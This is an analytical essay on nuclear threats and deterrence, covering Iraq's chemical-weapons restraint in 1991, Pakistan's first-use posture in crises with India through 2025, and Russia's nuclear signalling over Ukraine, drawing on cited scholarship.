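The recordings and documents that American forces captured after invading Iraq in 2003 are better evidence, because they show Saddam talking to his own advisers. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) describes a conversation from mid-January 1991, days after the Geneva meeting. Saddam wanted germ and chemical warheads ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and Israeli cities, but "Only in the case we are obliged and there is a great necessity." After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq hadn't used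 them because its sovereignty had not been in danger. Buch and Sagan conclude that he was saving the weapons to deter an unconventional attack and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. The coalition never marched on Baghdad, so the situation in which he had planned to use them never arose.

This is the best-supported explanation, but American nuclear weapons may still have played a part. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017) quotes a tape made a month before the invasion of Kuwait, in which Saddam predicted that the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard." *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on the captured records, finds that Iraqi leaders thought a nuclear strike was unlikely as long as the war stayed limited, but more likely if Iraq inflicted heavy losses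 on American troops. They prepared for one in case they had misjudged. These beliefs gave them a reason to hold back their chemical weapons even before Bush's written warning in January. If that is why they held back, America's possession of nuclear weapons deterred them, and the warning may have added little.

The chapter also reports that Iraq thought the prospect of oil being destroyed and of chemical attacks on America's regional allies could discourage a nuclear strike. Two of the acts Bush was trying to deter were thus part of Iraq's own deterrent.

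Technical problems don't explain the restraint very well. A Washington Institute discussion of the captured documents notes that Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programs, told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Iraq could also hit Israel and Saudi Arabia with conventional Scud missiles. On the battlefield, however, the weapons may not have been available. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons*, captured senior officers said their divisions had received no chemical munitions.

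Researchers still interpret these records differently. The Washington Institute discussion treats the case as a success for deterrence and attributes it to a combination of factors. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov 2013) concludes that American and Israeli deterrence played "only a minimal role." Neither conclusion gives much support to the popular belief that Bush's letter alone deterred Iraq.

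The United States stopped fighting soon after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam in power despite the oil-well fires. Buch and Sagan cite a CIA report in which Charles Duelfer found that Iraqi leaders thought their chemical and biological weapons had helped keep the Americans out of Baghdad. Officials on both sides therefore believed that their own deterrent had worked.

### Whether it was a nuclear threat at all

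In their 1998 memoir, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation, even for a chemical or biological attack, and that they had avoided "spoken or unspoken threats" of it. They thought it was bad practice to threaten something they did not intend to do, but they saw no reason to tell Iraq that they had ruled it out. Baker remembered the same decision, but he described giving Iraq the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible, which Bush and Scowcroft said they had avoided.

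The Pentagon did a little nuclear planning. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division of Iraq's Republican Guard, and planners reportedly told him seventeen. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed the idea. Iraq could have learned of American reluctance from the press. In October 1990 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that military officials had no plans to use nuclear weapons, even in response to a chemical attack.

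Downes and Glaser leave the case off their list of nuclear compellent threats because they find no nuclear threat in it. Even if they had found one, it would not have belonged on the list, because the hints about chemical weapons were meant to deter, while the United States used conventional force to compel Iraq to leave Kuwait.

Perkovich would probably call the warning an allusion at most. He argues that the common phrase "all options are on the table" is not a nuclear threat unless a leader also expresses willingness to use the weapons and orders physical preparations. He quotes a lawyer for US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, who wrote that American policy has always been to avoid direct nuclear threats. Betts's looser definition might cover Baker's hint. The case is therefore some evidence about hints backed by a huge arsenal, but very little about explicit nuclear threats.

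### The commitment trap

If Iraq had used its chemical weapons, Bush would have had to choose between launching a nuclear strike he had already ruled out and appearing to have bluffed. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

He lists five things that affect whether a target believes a threat: the threatener's interests, the military disadvantages of carrying it out, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from backing down. The target can estimate the first four before the threat is made. A new threat mainly changes the fifth. It deters because backing down would now damage the leader's reputation more, which also makes the leader more likely to carry out a response he or she would otherwise have avoided.

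Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10 percent chance of a chemical attack, and a 2 percent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.2 percent. If a threat halves the chance of attack to 5 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 30 percent, the overall chance becomes 1.5 percent, more than seven times as high. To avoid any increase, the threat would have to cut the chance of attack to about 0.7 percent.

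Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome would be. Sagan thinks any American nuclear use would do lasting damage by making other countries want their own nuclear weapons. Even the threats of 1991 had some effect of this kind. Rajiv Gandhi, the leader of India's Congress Party, said publicly for the first time that India should test and deploy nuclear weapons if the United States used them.

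Sagan's main historical example is Cuba. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned, in fairly vague terms, against placing offensive missiles there. When the missiles were found in October, he felt bound by his warning and told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." This is good evidence that even a vague warning can commit a president to respond, although it did not commit Kennedy to a nuclear response. Sagan acknowledges that no such commitment has led to nuclear use since 1945.

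The Gulf War fits Sagan's argument poorly. Iraq did two of the three things that Bush had said he would not tolerate, but Bush did not feel obliged to escalate, seemingly because his wording was vague or because he was already winning the war. Sagan worries more about later crises. Now that the memoirs have revealed the bluff, a future president who wants an enemy to believe a nuclear hint has a reason to make it more explicit.

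A threat can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Saddam feared a nuclear strike that would kill him, and he appears to have given a special missile unit authority to fire if Baghdad was destroyed. The unit had 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads. On January 28, 1991, American bombers hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. If the missile unit had mistaken a conventional explosion in Baghdad for a nuclear one, it might have launched.

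### The case for ambiguity

Defenders of "calculated ambiguity," Baker's name for the policy, argue that the United States has given up chemical and biological weapons and so can't retaliate in kind. William Cohen, defense secretary under President Clinton, argued in 1998 that keeping an adversary unsure of the American response contributed to American security. Perkovich adds that vague language helps leaders avoid commitment traps, because nobody can say exactly what they promised.

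An ambiguous threat also gives an enemy no line that it can safely approach. France makes this argument in a 2025 strategic review, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). The French government writes that its refusal to define its vital interests complicates an aggressor's calculations and discourages attempts to get around its deterrent.

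Sagan replies that a threat is weaker if it leaves the president free to do nothing, so the United States can't have both that freedom and the full deterrent effect. This is right if the target correctly judges how bound the president feels, but targets can misjudge. If al-Samarrai was telling the truth, Iraqi intelligence was certain of a nuclear response that Bush had already ruled out, and the United States deterred Iraq without being obliged to carry out the threat. A government can't count on such a mistake, which becomes less likely as retired officials reveal in their memoirs that past threats were bluffs.

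Officials also find it hard to stay vague. In April 1996 a Pentagon official named the B-61 nuclear bomb as the weapon of choice against a suspected Libyan chemical plant at Tarhunah, and the Pentagon then had to deny that it was considering a nuclear attack. In 1998 the head of Strategic Command told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Sagan would replace nuclear threats with an explicit promise of devastating conventional retaliation. He accepts that this would weaken deterrence somewhat, which is a serious drawback if the result could be a biological attack on a city.

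### What governments now declare

Since 1991 the United States has extended its nuclear warnings beyond chemical and biological weapons. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances," which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." These included attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the command and warning systems of those forces.

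The Biden administration's 2022 review used narrower language, saying nuclear weapons were meant to deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks." The 2018 review's language had already been at least as broad, although The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* presented the 2022 policy as a break with the past.

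Both formulas allow first use, and officials have not replaced them. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review and that the first Trump administration's declaratory policy "was very good." In August, he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, as Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

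The weapons behind the policy may change more than its wording. Colby wants more limited nuclear options because he thinks a president might refuse to order a strike whose consequences were out of proportion to the dispute. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that two senators had asked the defense secretary to drop such plans. Smaller weapons could make a nuclear threat against a non-nuclear attack more believable, but they would also make it easier for a president caught in the commitment trap to carry it out.

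In its 2021 Integrated Review, the British government promised not to use, or threaten to use, nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and are not in material breach of it. It reserved the right to review that promise if the future threat from weapons of mass destruction, or from "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact," made it necessary. Reserving the right to withdraw a reassurance is much weaker than threatening to retaliate. The promise never covered nuclear-armed states such as Russia and China, so the reservation does not affect them.

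France says its nuclear deterrent protects its vital interests against aggression by a state in any form, "whether nuclear or otherwise," and that it might fire a single nuclear warning shot first. This policy does not cover terrorist groups acting independently of a state. Russia widened its conditions for nuclear use in 2024. China is the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated that pledge in November 2025.

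### Whether such declarations deter

There is very little evidence on whether such threats deter. Perkovich observes that governments say their policies deter, but that it is very hard to measure when they do. In 1995, officers at Strategic Command cited the Gulf War as a reason to keep planning nuclear retaliation for chemical and biological attacks. Part of the official case therefore rests on an episode whose lesson is disputed.

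The vague wording makes the problem worse because almost no event would count as a failure of the policy. If no foreign government attacks a power grid, officials can credit the policy. If one does and the United States doesn't respond with nuclear weapons, they can say the attack was too small to count as "strategic."

Sabotage and terrorism are especially hard to deter with a nuclear threat because the victim may not know who was responsible. Sagan points out that a biological attack could look like a natural outbreak, and that one enemy could try to make the United States blame another. A government that expects to remain hidden has little reason to fear such a threat, however severe.

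The most convincing evidence would be a private record showing that a government dropped or scaled back a planned major non-nuclear attack because of another country's nuclear policy. The captured Iraqi files come closest. They show that Saddam Hussein feared American nuclear weapons and saved his worst weapons for an emergency, but so far they don't show that Washington's declarations in January 1991 changed his mind.

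## How far Pakistan's first-use posture restrains India

Pakistan's threat of first use has been tested several times, whereas NATO's may never have been, because Moscow may not have wanted to invade. India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan and has blamed it for a series of deadly attacks since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so Indian leaders have repeatedly had reason to strike. They have not invaded in that time, but their strikes have reached deeper into Pakistan with each crisis since 2016.

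### Two opposed doctrines

Pakistan refuses to promise that it won't use nuclear weapons first. It sees them as a way to offset India's conventional strength, much as NATO did with the Soviet Union. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear weapons, told two visiting Italian physicists when Pakistan might use them. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, list his four thresholds:

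- **Space.** India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- **Military.** India destroys a large part of Pakistan's army or air force.
- **Economic.** India strangles Pakistan's economy.
- **Domestic.** India destabilizes Pakistan politically or causes large-scale subversion inside it.

Kidwai didn't say how large "a large part" was, but he said that Pakistan's existence as a state would have to be at stake. Moeed Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, and Rizwan Zeb therefore think Kidwai was partly trying to reassure Western governments, which feared that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early in a war.

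Pakistan has since broadened the threat. After 2002, strategists discussed an Indian plan called Cold Start, in which brigade-sized forces would make quick, shallow attacks that stayed below Pakistan's nuclear thresholds. India said it had not adopted the plan, but Pakistan used it to justify the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometers. Pakistan also announced "full-spectrum deterrence," meaning it has nuclear options against threats of every size. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) argues that the lower threshold and ambiguity strengthen Pakistan's deterrent by leaving India uncertain.

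Kidwai's thresholds reserve nuclear use for threats to Pakistan's survival. That threat is believable, but it leaves India room for smaller attacks. Full-spectrum deterrence covers those attacks by threatening to answer even a shallow incursion with a Nasr missile, which is harder to believe because Pakistan would risk Indian nuclear retaliation over a few villages.

India has declared since 2003 that it will not use nuclear weapons first, except that it might use them to answer a chemical or biological attack. It does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, and its doctrine calls for massive retaliation. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) cites estimates of 190 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads as of January 2026. The arsenals are so close in size that nuclear superiority can't explain much about these crises.

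### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described how stability at the nuclear level can cause instability below it, which scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two states can destroy each other, neither wants a full-scale war. But if each is confident that the other won't let a small fight become nuclear, both may feel freer to start small fights.

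Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reports statistical support for this. Among pairs of nuclear-armed states, a shift from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute. That would turn a 2 percent chance into a 21 percent chance. However, the estimate is based on few pairs of states. Militarized disputes also include threats and shows of force, so the figure is weak evidence of how violent the disputes were.

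The paradox does not fully fit Pakistan. S. Paul Kapur, another political scientist, argued in 2005 that Pakistan benefits from nuclear danger rather than stability. Pakistan is protected only if India thinks a conventional war might turn nuclear, because otherwise India could answer Pakistani provocations with its stronger army. India's later strikes fit Snyder's version better, since Indian leaders seem to have concluded that a limited attack would not lead to a nuclear one.

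### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and seized heights near Kargil that overlook an important Indian road. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants. India fought its way uphill and used its air force, but it ordered its pilots not to cross the line. By May 28 it had lost two jets and a helicopter.

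On May 30 Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal." A spokesman soon denied that the secretary had meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then a White House official, later wrote that American intelligence had detected Pakistani nuclear preparations, but Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied moving any nuclear weapons. In July President Clinton told Pakistan to withdraw, and it did, so its nuclear weapons had not helped it keep the land it had taken.

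Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have kept India from widening the 1999 Kargil war. In 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons, India answered a Pakistani operation in Kashmir by sending its army across the international border toward Lahore. In 1999 it did not send its army across that border. Indian leaders also had a diplomatic reason to hold back, because restraint helped turn foreign governments against Pakistan.

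### India's attempt to compel Pakistan in 2001 and 2002

On December 13, 2001, gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, gave Pakistan a list of twenty people to hand over, and demanded a permanent end to anti-India militancy. It mobilized nearly 800,000 troops to back these demands, which made this a case of compellence. According to *Coercive Diplomacy* (2025), a study from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, India's army chief thought he was finally getting his chance to punish Pakistan.

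Pakistan's forces had less distance to cover and reached their positions first. India called off a commando raid it had planned for January. On January 12 Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, banned five militant groups, and the authorities then detained more than 800 people. The danger of war rose again in May, when gunmen killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp. Late that month Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days, and its ambassadors said publicly that it did not have a no-first-use policy.

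In June Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to promise that militants would permanently stop crossing into Indian-held Kashmir. By the end of the month the crossings had reportedly fallen by 90 percent. India withdrew its troops in October, although it had not won a lasting end to the militancy. The mobilization had cost about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties without a war. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, says India judged that it had achieved "some results." Downes and Glaser conclude that the concessions were superficial and soon reversed. Their view fits later events better, since militants from one of the banned groups attacked Mumbai six years later.

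Downes and Glaser count this as one of their ten nuclear compellent threats, but its nuclear element was weak. India's defense minister was warning of retaliation when he said that his country could survive a nuclear strike and that "Pakistan would be finished," and Sood reports that India was trying to play down nuclear weapons at the time. The crisis is better evidence that even a huge conventional threat may win little from a nuclear-armed target.

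It also provides the most direct evidence that Pakistan's posture restrained India. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said he had been "fairly certain" that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, though he doubted it would use them. He also expected an all-out war, which would have been a good reason to hold back even without nuclear weapons.

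### From restraint to air strikes

In November 2008 ten gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 174 people in Mumbai. India did not retaliate militarily, and neither country made a nuclear threat. Some Indian officials told Sood they thought Pakistan's first-use policy had deterred India. Others said India couldn't hit the group's leaders without killing civilians, and so relied on the United States to pressure Pakistan.

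India's approach changed under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who took office in 2014. After militants killed nineteen soldiers at Uri in September 2016, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control, attacked militant camps and returned before dawn. India had made small raids before without acknowledging them, but it announced this one. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so it didn't have to respond.

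In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least forty Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Twelve days later, twelve Indian jets crossed into Pakistan and bombed what India said was a militant training camp at Balakot. The target was outside Kashmir, in territory that India does not claim and had not attacked since the 1971 war. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot.

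Pakistan's military spokesman then drew attention to a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, by saying, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means." India reportedly prepared to fire missiles if Pakistan did not return the pilot. Each country told American officials that the other was readying nuclear weapons, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo later wrote that it took hours to persuade each that the other was not. Pakistan released the pilot on March 1. India credits its missile threat, while Pakistan calls the release a peace gesture. Even if the threat worked, India had asked for only a small concession.

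### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that Modi called for a "big, impactful" response. India first suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which guarantees Pakistan most of its river water. In 2002, when an Indian minister suggested scrapping the treaty, Pakistan had warned that economic strangulation would cross one of Kidwai's thresholds. In 2025 it said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war and respond "across the complete spectrum of National Power." Pakistan didn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons, and suspending the treaty doesn't by itself cut off the water, so the threshold remains untested.

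Early on May 7, India attacked nine sites in 25 minutes, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Fortune (2025) called these strikes India's deepest breach of Pakistani territory since 1971. India told Pakistan's military that it had avoided military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft.

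Both sides then used drones and missiles, and the fighting spread to air bases. Accounts differ on who struck air bases first. Sood writes that Pakistan attacked Indian air bases on the night of May 9, and that India responded the next morning by striking nine Pakistani airfields. Yusuf and Zeb say India was already hitting air bases when Pakistan began its main operation on May 10. Dawn's *Pakistan-India escalation* also puts the Indian strikes first, but counts only three bases hit that morning. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* warns that false reports during the fighting still make it hard to establish what happened. A ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. Indian time on May 10. Almost 70 people had been killed, according to a count Akhtar cites.

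The table compares India's use of force in the six crises.

| Crisis | Indian force | Farthest reach | Pakistani nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Infantry assaults and air strikes over about two months | India's own side of the Line of Control | Vague remark by an official; disputed reports of preparations |
| 2001–02 | Nearly 800,000 troops mobilized; no attack | Artillery fire across the line | Thresholds described; missile tests; refusal of no first use |
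| Mumbai, 2008 | None | None | None |
| Uri, 2016 | Five ground teams for one night | Just across the line | None |
| Balakot, 2019 | Twelve jets against one site | Pakistan outside Kashmir | Pointed mention of a National Command Authority meeting |
| May 2025 | Missiles and drones against nine militant sites, then airfields | Deep inside Pakistan | Reports of a planned National Command Authority meeting |

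The 2025 strikes differed from those of 2019 in their targets as well as their depth. Neither country attacked a military base in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

### Whether Trump stopped a nuclear war

The United States stayed out at first, and on May 8 Vice President JD Vance said the war was "fundamentally none of our business." Within a day the administration changed course, partly because of reports that Pakistan was about to convene its National Command Authority. Vance called Modi, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called officials in both countries. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and later said that "we stopped a nuclear conflict."

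The National Command Authority never met, as Pakistan's defense minister said on May 10. Yusuf and Zeb write that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif called a meeting and then canceled it. Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, says only that Pakistan didn't convene one, despite early reports and rumors. If Sharif did call a meeting, he may have been trying to alarm Washington as much as India. The report of a meeting seems to have had that effect either way.

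The Indian and Pakistani analysts, writing separately for the Carnegie Endowment, reached nearly the same conclusion about May 2025. Sood finds that neither country made a nuclear threat, and that the reported meeting was the only nuclear allusion or gesture. Yusuf and Zeb find no nuclear signaling "of note." Neither paper reports that either government believed it had received a nuclear threat. According to War on the Rocks, Pakistan held back its Babur cruise missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because firing it might have looked like nuclear escalation.

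This agreement is persuasive because the two countries dispute almost everything else about the fighting, but it doesn't show that there was no danger. The News' *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff* (2026), a Pakistani critique of the Carnegie research, argues that the lack of ultimatums isn't evidence that people overstate the risk of escalation. A later disclosure, from August 2026, supports that objection. India's former defense chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian drone searching for radars might have accidentally hit the Kirana Hills, the site of a Pakistani nuclear facility (The Week, *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?*, 2026). Pakistan could have mistaken such a hit for an attack on its arsenal.

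American diplomacy probably helped end a conventional war that could have turned nuclear. Trump's claim goes further, but there is no public evidence that either country was preparing to use nuclear weapons. American officials said they had alarming intelligence but haven't disclosed it.

### Narang's evidence on nuclear postures

The political scientist Vipin Narang has tested whether a posture like Pakistan's deters better than others. He studied six regional nuclear powers and sorted their postures into three types:

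- A **catalytic** posture uses the prospect of nuclear escalation to draw in a protector, usually the United States. Israel had this posture until 1991.
- An **assured retaliation** posture threatens nuclear strikes only in response to a nuclear attack, as India's does.
- An **asymmetric escalation** posture threatens first use against a conventional attack, as Pakistan's has since 1998.

Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, found that only asymmetric escalation deterred other states from starting and escalating conflicts. Assured retaliation did not deter intense conventional fighting. This would explain why India's nuclear weapons didn't keep Pakistani troops out of Kargil, while Pakistan's seem to have kept India from crossing the Line of Control in response.

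Reviewers of Narang's 2014 book found problems with this evidence. In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), Andrew Coe objects that Narang's statistics leave out whether a state faces a severe threat nearby, which could affect both its posture and its chance of being attacked. Narang replies that he controlled for the balance of conventional power. He adds that states in danger are more likely to choose asymmetric escalation and should be attacked more often, so if they are attacked less often, the true effect is probably even larger than his estimate.

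His reply works well for Pakistan but less well for France, the only other country he puts in this category. France had powerful allies, and other NATO countries lay between it and the Soviet army, so its posture may have had little to do with its safety. With only two such countries, it is hard to tell what the posture itself contributed.

Alexander Montgomery questions how Narang judged individual crises. Narang treats the India-Pakistan crises of 1986–87 and 1990 as failures of Pakistan's earlier, catalytic posture because India deployed troops. But India also deployed troops in 2001, and he counts that crisis as a success for asymmetric escalation. India didn't invade in any of the three. Pakistan also changed its posture the same year both countries tested nuclear weapons, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the new posture from that of openly having the bomb.

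The studies also predate India's strikes of 2016, 2019 and 2025 against Pakistan, whose posture was supposed to deter best. The posture has a drawback even where it works. Narang (2009) concluded in *Posturing for Peace?* that it had encouraged Pakistan to challenge India more aggressively, leading to more frequent and more intense crises.

### Why India has not gone further

India's choices fit the claim that Pakistan's posture prevents a full-scale war. Even in 2025 India seized no territory and sent no army across the border, so it stayed well below Kidwai's military and territorial thresholds. Akhtar argues that deterrence worked in 2025 "at the level at which it was designed to work." Sood also expects nuclear weapons to keep both countries from all-out war over territory. But India may not have wanted such a war. It was trying to punish militants and satisfy angry voters, and conquering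 part of Pakistan would have required enormous sacrifices for either purpose.

The evidence that Pakistan's posture does not stop limited strikes is stronger than the evidence that the posture has weakened. Full-spectrum deterrence was supposed to deter such strikes, and India has carried them out in three crises. But India had other reasons for its earlier restraint. In 2008 some officials thought India lacked the means to strike accurately, and its government was more cautious than Modi's. India's weapons and politics may have changed more than its opinion of Pakistan's nuclear threats.

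Pakistan's conventional strength and American mediation also explain a good deal of India's restraint. In 2002 Pakistan had its army in place before India was ready to attack, and in 2019 and 2025 its air force inflicted losses on India's. American officials helped to end most of the crises, and Yusuf and Zeb argue that Pakistan's nuclear signals were mainly efforts to make Washington restrain India. Fear of nuclear war is one of the main reasons Washington intervenes, so the effect of mediation can't be fully separated from that of nuclear deterrence. Mediation also explains why fighting stopped better than it explains why fighting started small, since in 2025 India limited its first strikes while the United States was staying out.

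Most likely, Pakistan's nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for India to consider seriously, and conventional forces and outside pressure limit the fighting below that level. Pakistan seems to be planning on this basis. After the 2025 war it announced a new Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, and Akhtar calls conventional strength "central to nuclear stability." If Pakistani leaders trusted nuclear threats to stop limited strikes, they would have less need for conventional strength.

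India and Pakistan had not fought another war by mid-October 2026, although the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, cites reports of firing along the Line of Control in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. The next crisis could be harder to contain. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would treat governments that sponsor terrorists the same as the terrorists. An Indian diplomat repeated both points at the United Nations in October 2026, according to IANS's *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'* (2026). Such promises make restraint harder for Indian leaders after another attack. India's arsenal may also be getting closer to ready for use. Akram (2026), in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, notes that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now lists 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first it has listed.

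## What Russia has signalled over Western aid to Ukraine

Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have limited India's response when Pakistani soldiers seized land near Kargil in 1999. Russia has tried to use its own nuclear weapons to limit the response to a much larger attack, its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia has aimed most of its nuclear signals at the United States and its NATO allies, which have armed Ukraine but not fought for it.

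Seven months into the war, the German research institute SWP judged in *Russia’s Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine* that Moscow was using nuclear rhetoric to deter foreign military intervention, discourage aid to Ukraine and coerce the government in Kyiv. Discouraging aid falls between deterrence and compellence, because Western weapons were already arriving.

### The invasion and the alert order

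When Putin announced the invasion on February 24, he reminded his audience that Russia was one of the world's most powerful nuclear states. Later in the speech, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history." The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, soon answered that NATO was a nuclear alliance too.

On February 27 Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert," citing Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials. *The Long Shadow*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, described only extra staff at the strategic forces' command posts. American officials saw no "muscle movements" in the forces. The Pentagon postponed a routine missile test to show restraint, but Russia still tested its new Sarmat intercontinental missile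 in April.

Russian officials then alternated between nuclear threats and reassurances. In March the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would use nuclear weapons only if the state's existence were threatened, but he also referred to Putin's warning of February 24 and said everyone understood what it meant. In August, during a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Putin and others repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Shoigu said Russia had no military need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

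The warnings resumed in September. CSIS links the change to the end of the conference, where Russia alone had blocked an agreement. But Ukraine had also just begun two successful offensives, and these seem the more important reason.

### September and October 2022

On September 21 Putin called up reservists and said Russia would use all the weapons it had to defend its territorial integrity. He added that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. In that speech he said the American bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had "created a precedent," according to ECFR's *Moscow’s mind games* (2025).

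The annexation extended the threat to the land Russia claimed. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had said that Russia's doctrines applied to all its territory, including land it might add later. By Moscow's account, Ukrainian soldiers advancing through their own country were now attacking Russia. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that Moscow may have wanted to compel Western governments to restrain Ukraine's offensives. Russia did not control all the land it had annexed, so it could not present the threat simply as a defense of what it held.

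On October 23 Russian officials began claiming that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb," a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, called their American and British counterparts about it, and the defense ministry said it was preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. Western governments feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for a nuclear strike. The claims coincided with a large Russian nuclear exercise. Williams and colleagues consider October 2022 the most intense month of signaling in the war's first year and a half.

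### What American officials believed and what they told Moscow

On October 6, President Biden said the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis, and that Putin was not joking about tactical nuclear weapons. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) attributes the heightened concern to only parts of the US administration.

The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence had at one point put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent. David Sanger of the *New York Times* gave a similar figure, but for one particular scenario, in which Ukraine broke through Russian lines and seemed ready to retake Crimea. If that scenario had a one-in-five chance of happening, for instance, it would have added only 10 percentage points to the overall risk.

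That November, the *New York Times* also reported that Russian military leaders had discussed when they might use a nuclear weapon, in conversations that didn't include Putin. Perkovich treats this period as an exception to Russia's usual bluster and concludes that Russian commanders were setting the stage for possible nuclear use to stop Ukraine's advance. But the White House said in early November that it had seen no sign of preparations. The *Times* report and the White House statement may both be true, since generals can discuss a strike without moving any warheads. The intelligence behind the more alarming accounts is still secret.

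The United States responded with its own warnings. In late September Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, promised "catastrophic consequences" if Russia used nuclear weapons. Western leaders did not publicly specify the consequences, but CSIS reports that they privately threatened conventional retaliation. Sagan had recommended a similar approach to deterring chemical and biological attacks. In November CIA director William Burns repeated the warning in person to Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

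Governments friendlier to Moscow objected as well. On October 26 India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu that using nuclear weapons would violate "the basic tenets of humanity." In early November Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

### Why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon

Russia's warnings of an imminent dirty bomb stopped shortly after Singh's call. That same week Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and claimed that it had never raised the possibility except in response to Western leaders. There are at least four explanations for why he held back:

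- **Western warnings deterred him.** The United States and its allies could have done enormous damage to Russian forces without using nuclear weapons. However, the signaling peaked about a month after Sullivan's warning, so the public warnings at least didn't calm Moscow quickly.
- **India and China restrained him.** Russia depended on both to buy its oil, and the timing of Singh's call fits. Xi's public statement came after the rhetoric had eased, so it can't have caused the change, although Beijing may have said something earlier in private.
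- **The disaster never came.** Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November without losing the force there, and new troops steadied the front. Ukraine did not get near Crimea.
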